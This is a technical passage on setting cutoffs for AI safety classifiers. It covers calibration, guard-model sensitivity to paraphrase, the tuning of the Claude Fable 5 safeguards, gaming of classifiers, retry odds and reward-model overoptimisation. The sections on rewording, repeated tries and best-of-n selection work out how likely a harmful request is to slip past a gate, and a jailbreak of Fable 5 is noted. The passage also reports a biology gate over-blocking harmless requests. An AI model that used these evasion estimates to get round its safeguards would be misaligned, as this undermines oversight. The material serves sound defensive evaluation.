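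The harness measures how much the right cutoff varies by source. For each dataset, it finds the cutoff that would give the target false-positive rate on that dataset alone, subtracts the shared cutoff, and takes the standard deviation of these differences. A small spread means that one cutoff suits all the sources about equally well. The measure requires harmless examples, so it can't cover datasets made up entirely of attacks. It is also in units of score, and a difference of 0.1 can matter a lot or not at all, depending on how many scores fall in that range. A deployer would learn more from the false-positive rate on each source at the shared cutoff. At that cutoff, this detector's false-positive rate was 1.0% overall, 1.4% on harmless prompts from WildGuard's dataset, and 2.7% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts likely to set off an injection detector.

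The paper also shows that F1 is a weak guide to choosing a cutoff. In five rounds of training and testing on different splits of the data, the cutoff with the best F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 itself stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. Goehausen and Sousa call this tight clustering, but it seems to show that F1 barely changes with the cutoff, while the false-positive rate changes a lot. Their budgeted cutoff flagged 1.0% of harmless samples and caught 95.4% of attacks. The cutoff of 0.5, which had the best F1, flagged 4.2% and caught 98.9%.

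Precision was above 98% at both cutoffs on their data because about 73% of the samples were attacks. If 1% of a customer's traffic were attacks, about 49% of flags would be correct at the budgeted cutoff and 19% at the 0.5 cutoff.

An advertised false-positive rate can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the rate a customer will get. Lakera, a competitor, advertises rates as low as 0.1–0.2%. Goehausen and Sousa say the figure comes from Lakera's own benchmark, with the product calibrated for each customer. In published third-party results, Lakera's detector flagged 0.7% of harmless samples in one public dataset, 12.4% in NotInject, 17.4% in WildGuard's harmless prompts and 29.5% in ILION-Bench. Some of these sets are deliberately hard, and a rival chose the comparison, but a customer who skipped the calibration would still have no reason to expect 0.2%.

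The error rate published for a cutoff is sometimes an arithmetic mistake. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, re-analysed DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents. DonkeyRail flags a reply that overlaps too much with the documents the agent retrieved. One version had a published false-positive rate of 50.0036% at a cutoff of 0.5, but Xiao counted 23 flags among 1,500 harmless items, a rate of 1.5%.

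This version of the classifier makes a single split on one measure of overlap, so it gives every item one of two scores. Suppose they are 0.98 and 0. Any cutoff between them flags the same items, including 1.5% of the harmless ones, while a cutoff of 0 flags everything. The evaluation code had no recorded result for a cutoff of 0.5, so it interpolated linearly between 1.5% at the high score and 100% at the low one. This gave a false-positive rate of about 50%, which no cutoff on this classifier produces.

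The same code produced the published operating points for all 21 versions of the classifier, and direct counting changed the false-positive rate for 19 of them. For a version with many different scores, the error was small (2.16% instead of 1.93%). AUROC was unaffected, so checking only the ranking would not have revealed the error. Applying the cutoff to each item and counting the results avoids it.

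### One average, several groups

A correct count can still mislead if it mixes groups that the gate treats differently. Xiao tested DonkeyRail on 192 legitimate replies that one model wrote, in equal numbers for four kinds of email task, and the classifier flagged 36% of them:

| Task | Legitimate replies flagged, of 48 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgement | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 2 |
| Template reuse | 31 |
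| Quotation | 37 |

The 36% false-alarm rate depends on Xiao's decision to use equal numbers of each kind of reply. The classifier flagged every quotation and template reply that fully did what the user had asked, so an office that mostly quoted documents would find the gate unusable, while one that only acknowledged messages would see no false alarms. Raising the cutoff until the classifier flagged none of a separate set of 192 legitimate replies didn't fix this. At that cutoff, it detected only one of 19 replies that spread the planted instruction, and it still flagged 15 of the 192 legitimate replies in the table, which used new templates.

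Anthropic's classifiers show the same problem at a much lower average. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to red-teamers in their 2025 study refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, because they had favoured robustness in both its design and its cutoffs. An improved version refused about 1.74%, and let fewer attacks through when the researchers replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. A higher cutoff alone could have reduced refusals, but it would have let more attacks through. Since both errors fell, the classifier itself must have got better at telling harmful from harmless. (Red-teamers hadn't attacked the improved version directly, so its advantage against people who adapt to it may be smaller.)

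The version for chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Its false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, which collects school and university exam questions, but 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, which experts write at graduate level. The 0.38-point increase was therefore a poor guide to how often the gate would affect a particular user. A research chemist would have run into it on about one question in four, while a student would rarely have noticed it.

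Cunningham and colleagues' later two-stage system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, but even with an overall rate that low, a gate could serve one group badly. If one request in a thousand were a graduate chemistry question, a gate could refuse half of those questions without exceeding 0.05% overall. Someone setting a cutoff for a service that chemists use needs to know the refusal rate for chemists.

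### Claude Fable 5 as a public choice of operating point

Companies rarely explain in public why a gate flags as much as it does, but Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When its classifiers flagged a request as involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 handled it instead. Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

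Its reasoning follows the cost rule without assigning numbers. A miss could allow catastrophic misuse in biology, while a false alarm does less harm because an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal. Both are reasons for a lower cutoff. The simple rule doesn't account for release delays, and Anthropic later wrote that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

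The 5% is an average rate per session, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of triggering the safeguards, about 4.9% of sessions would include a fallback. The rate also varied widely between users. Anthropic routed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, so biologists triggered the safeguards constantly, while programmers could work for days without triggering them.

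Anthropic's original plan for a different safeguard, aimed at people using Fable 5 to develop competing models, would have affected users even more unevenly. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Users noticed the biology gate quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set it off, that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and that the over-blocking became a running joke. (One user complained that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made.)

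Misses created pressure in the opposite direction. A jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and Anthropic temporarily suspended access to the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is a true-positive rate for one technique, and it means little without a false-positive rate, since a gate that blocked everything would reach 100%.

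In August, Anthropic announced a change that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says it rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing benign uses in detail, then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Its diagram shows the boundary moving to allow more content that is very likely benign, but the announcement doesn't give a numerical cutoff. Retraining changes the classifier's scores, so even the same number would be a different cutoff afterward.

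Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5, and health professionals can get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, because Anthropic considers these subjects dual-use (valuable for both medicine and weapons). The weaker model is now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which presumably makes each remaining false alarm a little less disruptive.

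Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't give a rate for either the old classifier or the new one. Outsiders could see that both false alarms and misses fell with Sharma and colleagues' classifiers. Here they can't tell whether misses rose, so they can't work out how much of the 85% drop in false alarms came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

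The 85% figure has been described in two ways. In August, it was the drop in all biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version, described it as the drop in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would match only if nearly all the fallbacks had come from requests of that kind.

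The same announcement says that the new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives". Further down, it describes the figure as a drop of around 60% in interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop occurred because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Flags on that work were correct under the old rules, and the new rules remove them without making the classifier more accurate. Comparing false-positive rates over time therefore requires checking that the definition of "harmless" hasn't changed.

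Comparing two versions of one model also gives a rough measure of how much false alarms reduce performance. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has more permissive safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable, with Opus 4.8 completing any task that triggered the cybersecurity safeguards. Some of the five-point gap may be chance, but this is the kind of figure to use for A in the cost rule.

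The arrangement is still in place as of the latest release, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos through verification programmes that Anthropic has recently expanded. Harmful requests should be much rarer among biologists whose identity and work Anthropic has checked, and a false alarm does them more harm because biology is their job. Both are reasons to give that group a higher cutoff than the public gets.

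## Checking the scores near the cutoff

The cost rule depends on the odds of harm at the cutoff, so a cutoff chosen that way is only as reliable as the scores near it. Those scores can be wrong on average, and they can change when someone rewords a request without changing what they are asking for. Both problems occur even when nobody is trying to get past the gate.

### Testing calibration

A calibration test sorts labelled items into bins by score, then compares the average score in each bin with the share of its items that are harmful. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. The scores are calibrated where the points lie on the diagonal and too high where the points fall below it.

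Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin b holds n_b of the N items, with average score s_b and harmful share h_b, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |h_b − s_b|, summed over the bins.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 requests:

| Score | Requests | Average score | Share harmful | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 9,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
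| 0.2–0.4 | 500 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7 because the company thinks a refusal is justified only if a request has at least a 70% chance of being harmful. In the bin around that cutoff, only 40% of requests are harmful, so most refusals there are mistakes. The expected calibration error (ECE) is still only 0.02, because that bin holds just 1% of requests and barely affects the average. The bottom bin holds 90% of requests, but a small gap there between the scores and the actual rate of harm changes no decisions.

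ECE is even less informative when harm is rare. The tenfold rise in harmful requests makes the running gate's converted scores about ten times too low near the cutoff, but the ECE would still be below 0.001.

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge which of two answers to general reasoning, knowledge, maths and coding questions was better, and to state their confidence. Many models stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. The paper proposes a measure that counts only verdicts with very high or very low confidence, since a pipeline would accept or discard those automatically. Two models with ECEs of 30% and 31% scored 2.7 and 7.0 on this measure. A safety gate similarly needs a measure that counts only the scores near its cutoff.

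A random sample of traffic contains few requests near the cutoff. In the table, the bin around the cutoff has only 100 requests, so the 40% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 370 labelled requests from that bin. A random sample would need about 37,000 labelled requests to include that many, so sampling directly from the bin takes far less labelling. Even direct sampling doesn't work for the running gate, because only about 1 in 840 requests at the cutoff is harmful. The deployer instead has to score separate sets of harmful and harmless requests and combine the results with an estimate of the base rate.

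### Guard models and overconfidence

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. They took each guard's probabilities for its two possible verdicts, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and compared its confidence in the verdict it chose with how often it was right. (This version of ECE puts a confident "safe" and a confident "unsafe" in the same bin, so a gate's owner should bin by the harmfulness score instead.)

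On prompts, average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project. The usual error was overconfidence. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On jailbreak prompts, it had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so a guard can classify attacks well and still be poorly calibrated.

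Guards don't always score the text they are supposed to. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard a blank response to assess. The guards assigned it about a 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% to 29% after an unsafe one.

The researchers then tried three corrections, none of which requires retraining the guard:

| Correction | How it works | Average ECE on prompts | Average ECE on responses |
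|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Divides the log-odds of each verdict by a constant fitted to labelled data | Fell for 4 of 6 guards | Fell for 8 of 9 |
| Contextual calibration | Scores an input with no content, such as a space, and removes that bias from every score | Fell for 5 of 6 | Fell for 2 of 9 |
| Batch calibration | Estimates the bias from a batch of unlabelled items | Fell for none | Fell for 5 of 9 |

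Most of the gains were small. Contextual calibration reduced Llama Guard 2's ECE on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0%, but raised MD-Judge's ECE on responses from 11.4% to 33.3%. The temperature scaling test was hard because the researchers fitted each constant on one small dataset and used it on all the others, as deployers often have to do.

Calibration varies a lot among later guards. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a guard that gives only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for a new guard that compares how well "safe" and "unsafe" explain the text. The paper also reports how often each guard is wrong with more than 90% confidence. This is more useful than ECE for a gate with a high cutoff, because a high cutoff can't prevent those errors.

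General-purpose models used as moderators have been overconfident too. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six small or mid-sized open models, some years old, on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Fitting one temperature per model reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranked, missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged almost everything. Its overall ECE was 0.37, but on live traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, it would be close to 0.73. An ECE measured on an even mix of harmful and harmless items is therefore a poor estimate of the ECE in deployment.

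Rescaling doesn't always fix the problem. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) covers a model that scored 142,658 online comments for toxicity.

When the model in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* gave comments a score of 0.97, on average only 49% of human raters called them toxic. A flexible rescaling that preserved the order of the scores halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on natural traffic, to 0.13.

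Rescaling can also change a gate's operating point by accident. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, so it leaves every verdict unchanged if the cutoff is 0.5, where the log-odds are zero. At any other cutoff, some verdicts change. With a temperature of 5, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69, so a gate with a cutoff of 0.9 would stop flagging that item. To keep the same verdicts, the deployer has to rescale the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.61. Contextual calibration adds a constant to the log-odds, so it changes verdicts even at 0.5.

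### Calibrated scores that can't gate

Alves and Vermeersch tested self-reported confidence that was well calibrated, but no cutoff on it allowed any answers to be automated at 95% accuracy, or even at 90%. The model answered 81% of questions correctly, and its stated confidence took only eight distinct values, clustered near 81%.

Alves and Vermeersch explain the result with a standard decomposition of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one):

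Brier score = reliability error − resolution + o(1 − o),

where o is the overall share of right answers. Reliability error is like ECE but squares the gaps. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin differs from the overall accuracy:

resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (o_b − o)²,

where o_b is the share of right answers in bin b. If every bin is about 81% accurate, resolution is close to zero, and knowing the score doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

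| Score | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score | Answers automated at 90% accuracy | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Laya, a model built for yes-or-no decisions | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Self-reported confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |
| The same value for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0% | 0% |

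Before rescaling, the probe's Brier score was no better than a constant prediction's, because its calibration error cancelled out its resolution. Rescaling removed the calibration error and reduced the Brier score to 0.09, the lowest of any method in the study. But good calibration may not be enough. Laya's scores were well calibrated and spread over a continuous range, yet almost none of its answers qualified at 95%. A buyer therefore needs to know how much work can be automated, or how much harm can be caught, using the score at the error rate the gate requires.

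A larger model might report its own confidence better than the small one in this study, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

### When the wording changes but the meaning doesn't

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase responses and then rescored them with six guard models. These guards score how safe a response is, with a cutoff of 0.5. The table gives the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase got the opposite verdict:

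| Guard model | Original score 0–0.25 (unsafe) | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75–1 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

The middle column shows what one would expect near a cutoff. The first column is more worrying because it suggests that rewording often gets responses accepted even when they were confidently scored as unsafe. But these figures probably overstate the problem, since a response is counted if even one of its paraphrases flips. If each response had ten paraphrases that flipped independently, a 50% rate would mean that only about 7% of paraphrases flipped. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that some groups contained only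 a handful of responses.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. Only 64% of the pairs that the filtering language model labeled equivalent at its basic setting actually were, though stricter settings were more precise. In one pair, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, but a guard arguably should score those sentences differently.

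Pinneri and Louizos provide cleaner evidence from refusals they checked by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average safety score of 0.98. But after at least one prompt, the scores of this refusal and another with the same meaning differed by 0.96. The model therefore made rare but large errors on plainly harmless text.

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give paraphrases similar scores, which reduced flips and improved accuracy for most of the guards. One version of the training had very few flips because it pushed scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. A gate that passes everything never changes its verdict, so a flip rate means little without the gate's operating point.

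The wording of the developer's instructions to a model is another source of noise. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models that accept images and text to label inputs as safe or unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same instruction. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation of a single input's score across wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and dataset. The models most often mislabeled the inputs whose scores varied most.

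Averaging the 15 scores considerably improved negative log-likelihood, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The average beat the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, even though the researchers had used the test answers to pick that wording. Averaging three wordings gave 60% of the improvement and averaging seven gave 83%, so most of the benefit doesn't require 15 model calls per input.

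After calibration with labelled data, a single wording did slightly better than the average across wordings on the dataset used for fitting, but the average did better on a second dataset for six of the seven models. Averaging therefore seems most useful when a deployer expects traffic to differ from the test data.

Neither the uncalibrated nor the calibrated scores stayed within the false-positive limit on new data. Weng, Li and Martin set cutoffs to flag at most 5% of safe inputs in the first dataset's training examples. On new examples from that dataset, the uncalibrated scores flagged 5.4% to 6.0% of safe inputs. On the second dataset, they flagged 16.2% to 17.4%, and the calibrated scores flagged 17.4% to 19.5%, even though calibration had improved the probabilities.

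How many unsafe inputs the gate catches also depends on how the developer chooses the wording. When the researchers chose each model's wording by negative log-likelihood, the gate caught 17% of unsafe inputs on the first dataset. When they chose it by performance at the 5% limit, the gate caught 31%, with nearly the same false-positive rate. For two models, the first method had selected wordings that ranked unsafe inputs below safe ones more often than not. Those wordings scored well only because they made the models less confident in their mistakes.

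Judges add a written policy, which someone can also reword. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges records of what AI agents had done and asked whether the agents had complied with a safety policy. They rewrote the policy by restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved the meaning. The researchers also reran the original policy unchanged, to see how often verdicts flipped anyway:

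| Judge | Flips on an identical rerun | Extra flips from equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | none |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips were ordinary run-to-run noise, but without the reruns it would have looked very sensitive to wording. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rewrite that moved the exceptions had the largest effect, adding 9.1 points of flips. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge, showed no extra sensitivity to wording, but its verdicts changed on 6.3% of identical reruns, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

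The judges did respond to the policy's content. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. But for the four smaller judges, between 18% and 43% of the flips in the rewording tests came from equivalent rewrites of the policy on cases that human annotators considered clear. Near a pass mark, part of a judge's result therefore depends on who drafted the policy. (Whether the judge is right about red-team outputs is a separate question.)

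### Rewording noise in the running gate

Suppose rewording a request moves its score in the running gate with a standard deviation of 0.5. A harmful request with an average score of 2.4 is just above the cutoff of 2.326, so it passes whenever the wording lowers its score by more than 0.074, or 0.148 standard deviations. The chance of passing is Φ(−0.148), or about 44%. For a request that averages 3.3, it is Φ(−1.948), or about 2.6%.

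| Average score across wordings | Chance that a random wording passes | Chance that two wordings get different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 44% | 49% |
| 2.8 | 17% | 28% |
| 3.3 | 2.6% | 5% |
| 4.0 | 0.04% | under 0.1% |

These odds are for someone who writes a request once, in whatever words come to mind, and they are much better for someone who deliberately keeps rephrasing it.

Suppose this noise is already included in the standard deviation of 1 in the gate's two curves. If everyone reworded their request once, about 18% of harmful requests would get a different verdict, and about two thirds of the false alarms on harmless requests would go to different people. A dashboard that tracks only the true-positive and false-positive rates would not show this, because they would stay at 75% and 1%.

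Averaging scores over several wordings narrows both curves. If the noise is independent across wordings, averaging three of them and resetting the cutoff to keep false positives at 1% raises the true-positive rate from 75% to about 83%. With very many wordings, the rate approaches about 87%. If the deployer leaves the cutoff at 2.326, three wordings reduce false positives to about 0.5% but raise the true-positive rate only to 77%, so most of the gain in true positives depends on resetting the cutoff.

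### The rescoring check

The basic check is to rescore items near the cutoff with equivalent wordings and report the share whose verdict flips. Because the check uses only verdicts, it also works for a judge that answers yes or no. Such a judge's cutoff is hidden, but the items near it are the ones whose verdicts change on identical reruns.

The check starts with those reruns, because only flips beyond the rerun rate are due to wording. The next step is to reword the parts that can vary in practice, which may be the user's request, the instructions to the guard or the written policy, and to test each part separately. People should confirm that the meaning is unchanged, because many false paraphrases got through Pinneri and Louizos's automatic filter. The comparison with the original should take one rewording at a time, because counting an item as flipped if any paraphrase flips makes the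 flip rate grow with the number of paraphrases.

It helps to report flip rates by distance from the cutoff. At the cutoff, even slight noise makes two verdicts disagree about half the time, so a high flip rate there is unavoidable. The distance over which flips continue is more informative. In the running gate, with rewording noise of 0.5, 28% of pairs still disagree for requests whose scores average 2.8. If the noise were 0.3, 11% would disagree. About 200 items at each distance are enough to tell these two rates apart.

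Distances from the cutoff should be measured on the original score scale and kept fixed when comparing versions. Pinneri and Louizos found that temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the middle band from 50% to 3%. Temperature scaling can't change any verdict at a cutoff of 0.5, so the rate fell only because items moved into different bands.

The last step is to count flips in each direction, separately for harmful and harmless items. If flips from pass to block roughly balance those from block to pass, the wording is adding noise, and averaging should help. If nearly all flips go one way, the new wording has shifted the scores and the gate needs a new cutoff. When Weng, Feng and Xie added irrelevant details such as version numbers to a policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly from safe to unsafe. An edit that looks administrative can therefore make a gate stricter, so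 it warrants the same check as a change to the cutoff.

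## Testing what happens when the score becomes a target

The error rates so far apply to a gate that nobody is trying to get around. Once a score is used to make decisions, people change what they submit to get a permitted score. Training and selection start to favour whatever the scoring model rates well, and developers adjust a system until it passes. The scores can then improve while what they are meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

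### Paying to cross the line

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game. A "Jury" publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant" sees it and may spend money or effort to change their input before the Jury applies it. The paper's example is a school that favours applicants from homes with many books, because books in the home predict success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

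The Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so crossing the line gains 2. It crosses whenever the smallest penalty for doing so is less than 2. Otherwise it stays where it is, because moving part of the way incurs a penalty and gains nothing. Cases therefore gather just past the line.

Suppose that, in the running example, anyone whose request would score above the gate's cutoff of 2.326 rewords it to lower the score by up to 1 point, since bigger changes would remove what they want. Every request that would have scored between 2.326 and 3.326 now passes. The gate catches 37 of every 100 harmful requests instead of 75. Because harmless users reword too, false alarms fall from 9,999 per million requests to about 440, and the share of flags that are correct rises from 0.74% to nearly 8%. A team that tracked only complaints and the share of correct flags would think the gate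 had improved.

If everyone rewords their requests, about 9,600 extra requests per million score just below the cutoff, which is easy to see. If only the people with harmful requests reword them, there are just 38 extra, and random variation would hide them among the roughly 3,000 harmless requests that normally score within 0.1 below the cutoff.

The theory's remedy is to lower the cutoff by as much as people can lower their scores. With the cutoff at 1.326, only requests that originally scored above 2.326 stay blocked, so the gate again blocks 75% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. But about 8% of harmless requests now have to be reworded to get through, and if harmless users don't know this or don't bother, the false-positive rate is 9.2%.

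A better remedy, where it's available, is to score features that people can't change without losing something they want. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer can easily change the length of a message but loses income by removing a link or a phone number. They then simulated how spammers would respond to a standard classifier and to one designed around these assumptions. The second classifier did better after even a small amount of gaming, including when the assumptions were somewhat wrong. For a guard model, the feature to score is presumably the usable instructions in a harmful answer, since an attacker loses little by changing the tone.

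This works for fairly simple cost structures. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a classifier that small changes can't improve is intractable, under a similar assumption. A general method for choosing a cutoff that holds up against every kind of gaming is therefore unlikely.

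### Trying again

The Contestant in that game knows the classifier and makes one good move. Someone who knows nothing about the gate can just keep trying. With the rewording noise from the previous section, a harmful request that averages 3.3 has a 2.6% chance of passing in any one wording. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n passes is

1 − (1 − 0.026)ⁿ,

which is about 23% for ten tries and about 93% for a hundred.

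| Average score across wordings | One try | Ten tries | A hundred tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 44% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| 2.8 | 17% | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 3.3 | 2.6% | 23% | 93% |
| 4.0 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

Averaged over all harmful requests, the gate blocks 75% of single tries, but it stops about 46% of people who try ten wordings and about 26% of those who try a hundred. A true-positive rate is measured per request, so a deployer who cares about what determined people can get needs the rate per person at a stated number of tries.

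The independence assumption can make these figures too high or too low. If the gate is deterministic, submitting the same text a hundred times is no better than submitting it once. Different wordings from one person also tend to resemble each other. If half the variance of the noise is common to all of a person's wordings, the 23% falls to about 15% and the 93% to about 41%. But a person who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next try, and people who share what worked effectively pool their tries. Finding the real figure requires letting testers make repeated attempts and recording how many they needed.

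Someone who keeps trying also accumulates flags, about 38 on average before the first pass if each attempt has a 2.6% chance of passing. Those flags are useful to a service that reviews accounts as well as single requests.

### Optimising against the score

Retrying can also be automated. Suppose the gate in the running example scores answers instead of requests, and a service drafts 16 answers and sends the one with the lowest harm score. The gate blocks that answer only if it would have blocked all 16. If all 16 are harmful and their scores are independent, the chance of this is 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%. The same gate now catches far less because the service uses the gate's own score to choose which answer it checks. Drafts of an answer to one question aren't independent, so the real effect would be smaller. Selecting with one model's score and gating with another's avoids most of this problem,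 provided that the two models don't make the same mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this sort of pressure affects quality. The researchers studied reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers. As they optimised answers against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose only at first and then fell.

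One of their methods was best-of-n: draw n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far this moves the model from its original behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of answers, using

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, and d = √KL.

The gain in gold score then followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

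| n | KL | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning, in which training changes the model itself, followed a different formula, R = d(α − β log d), and used much more KL for the same improvement. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be carried over to the other.

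For large n, the highest of n draws from a standard normal curve averages about √(2 log n), a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses. Since d also grows roughly as √(log n), the highest score rises roughly in proportion to d, which explains the αd term. The fall is harder to explain. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent normal noise of the same variance, half of every gain in proxy score would be real, so true quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Since the gold score did fall, the proxy's errors must be worse than that kind of noise, at least among the unusual answers that heavy selection finds.

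*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when n is small and each possible answer is very rare, which may not be true of a model that refuses in a few stock phrases.

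*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) showed that under best-of-n, true quality has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall throughout, or fall then rise. Overoptimisation is therefore not certain, and if quality peaks, one can search for the peak. But this requires measuring true quality, because the proxy score rises in all four cases.

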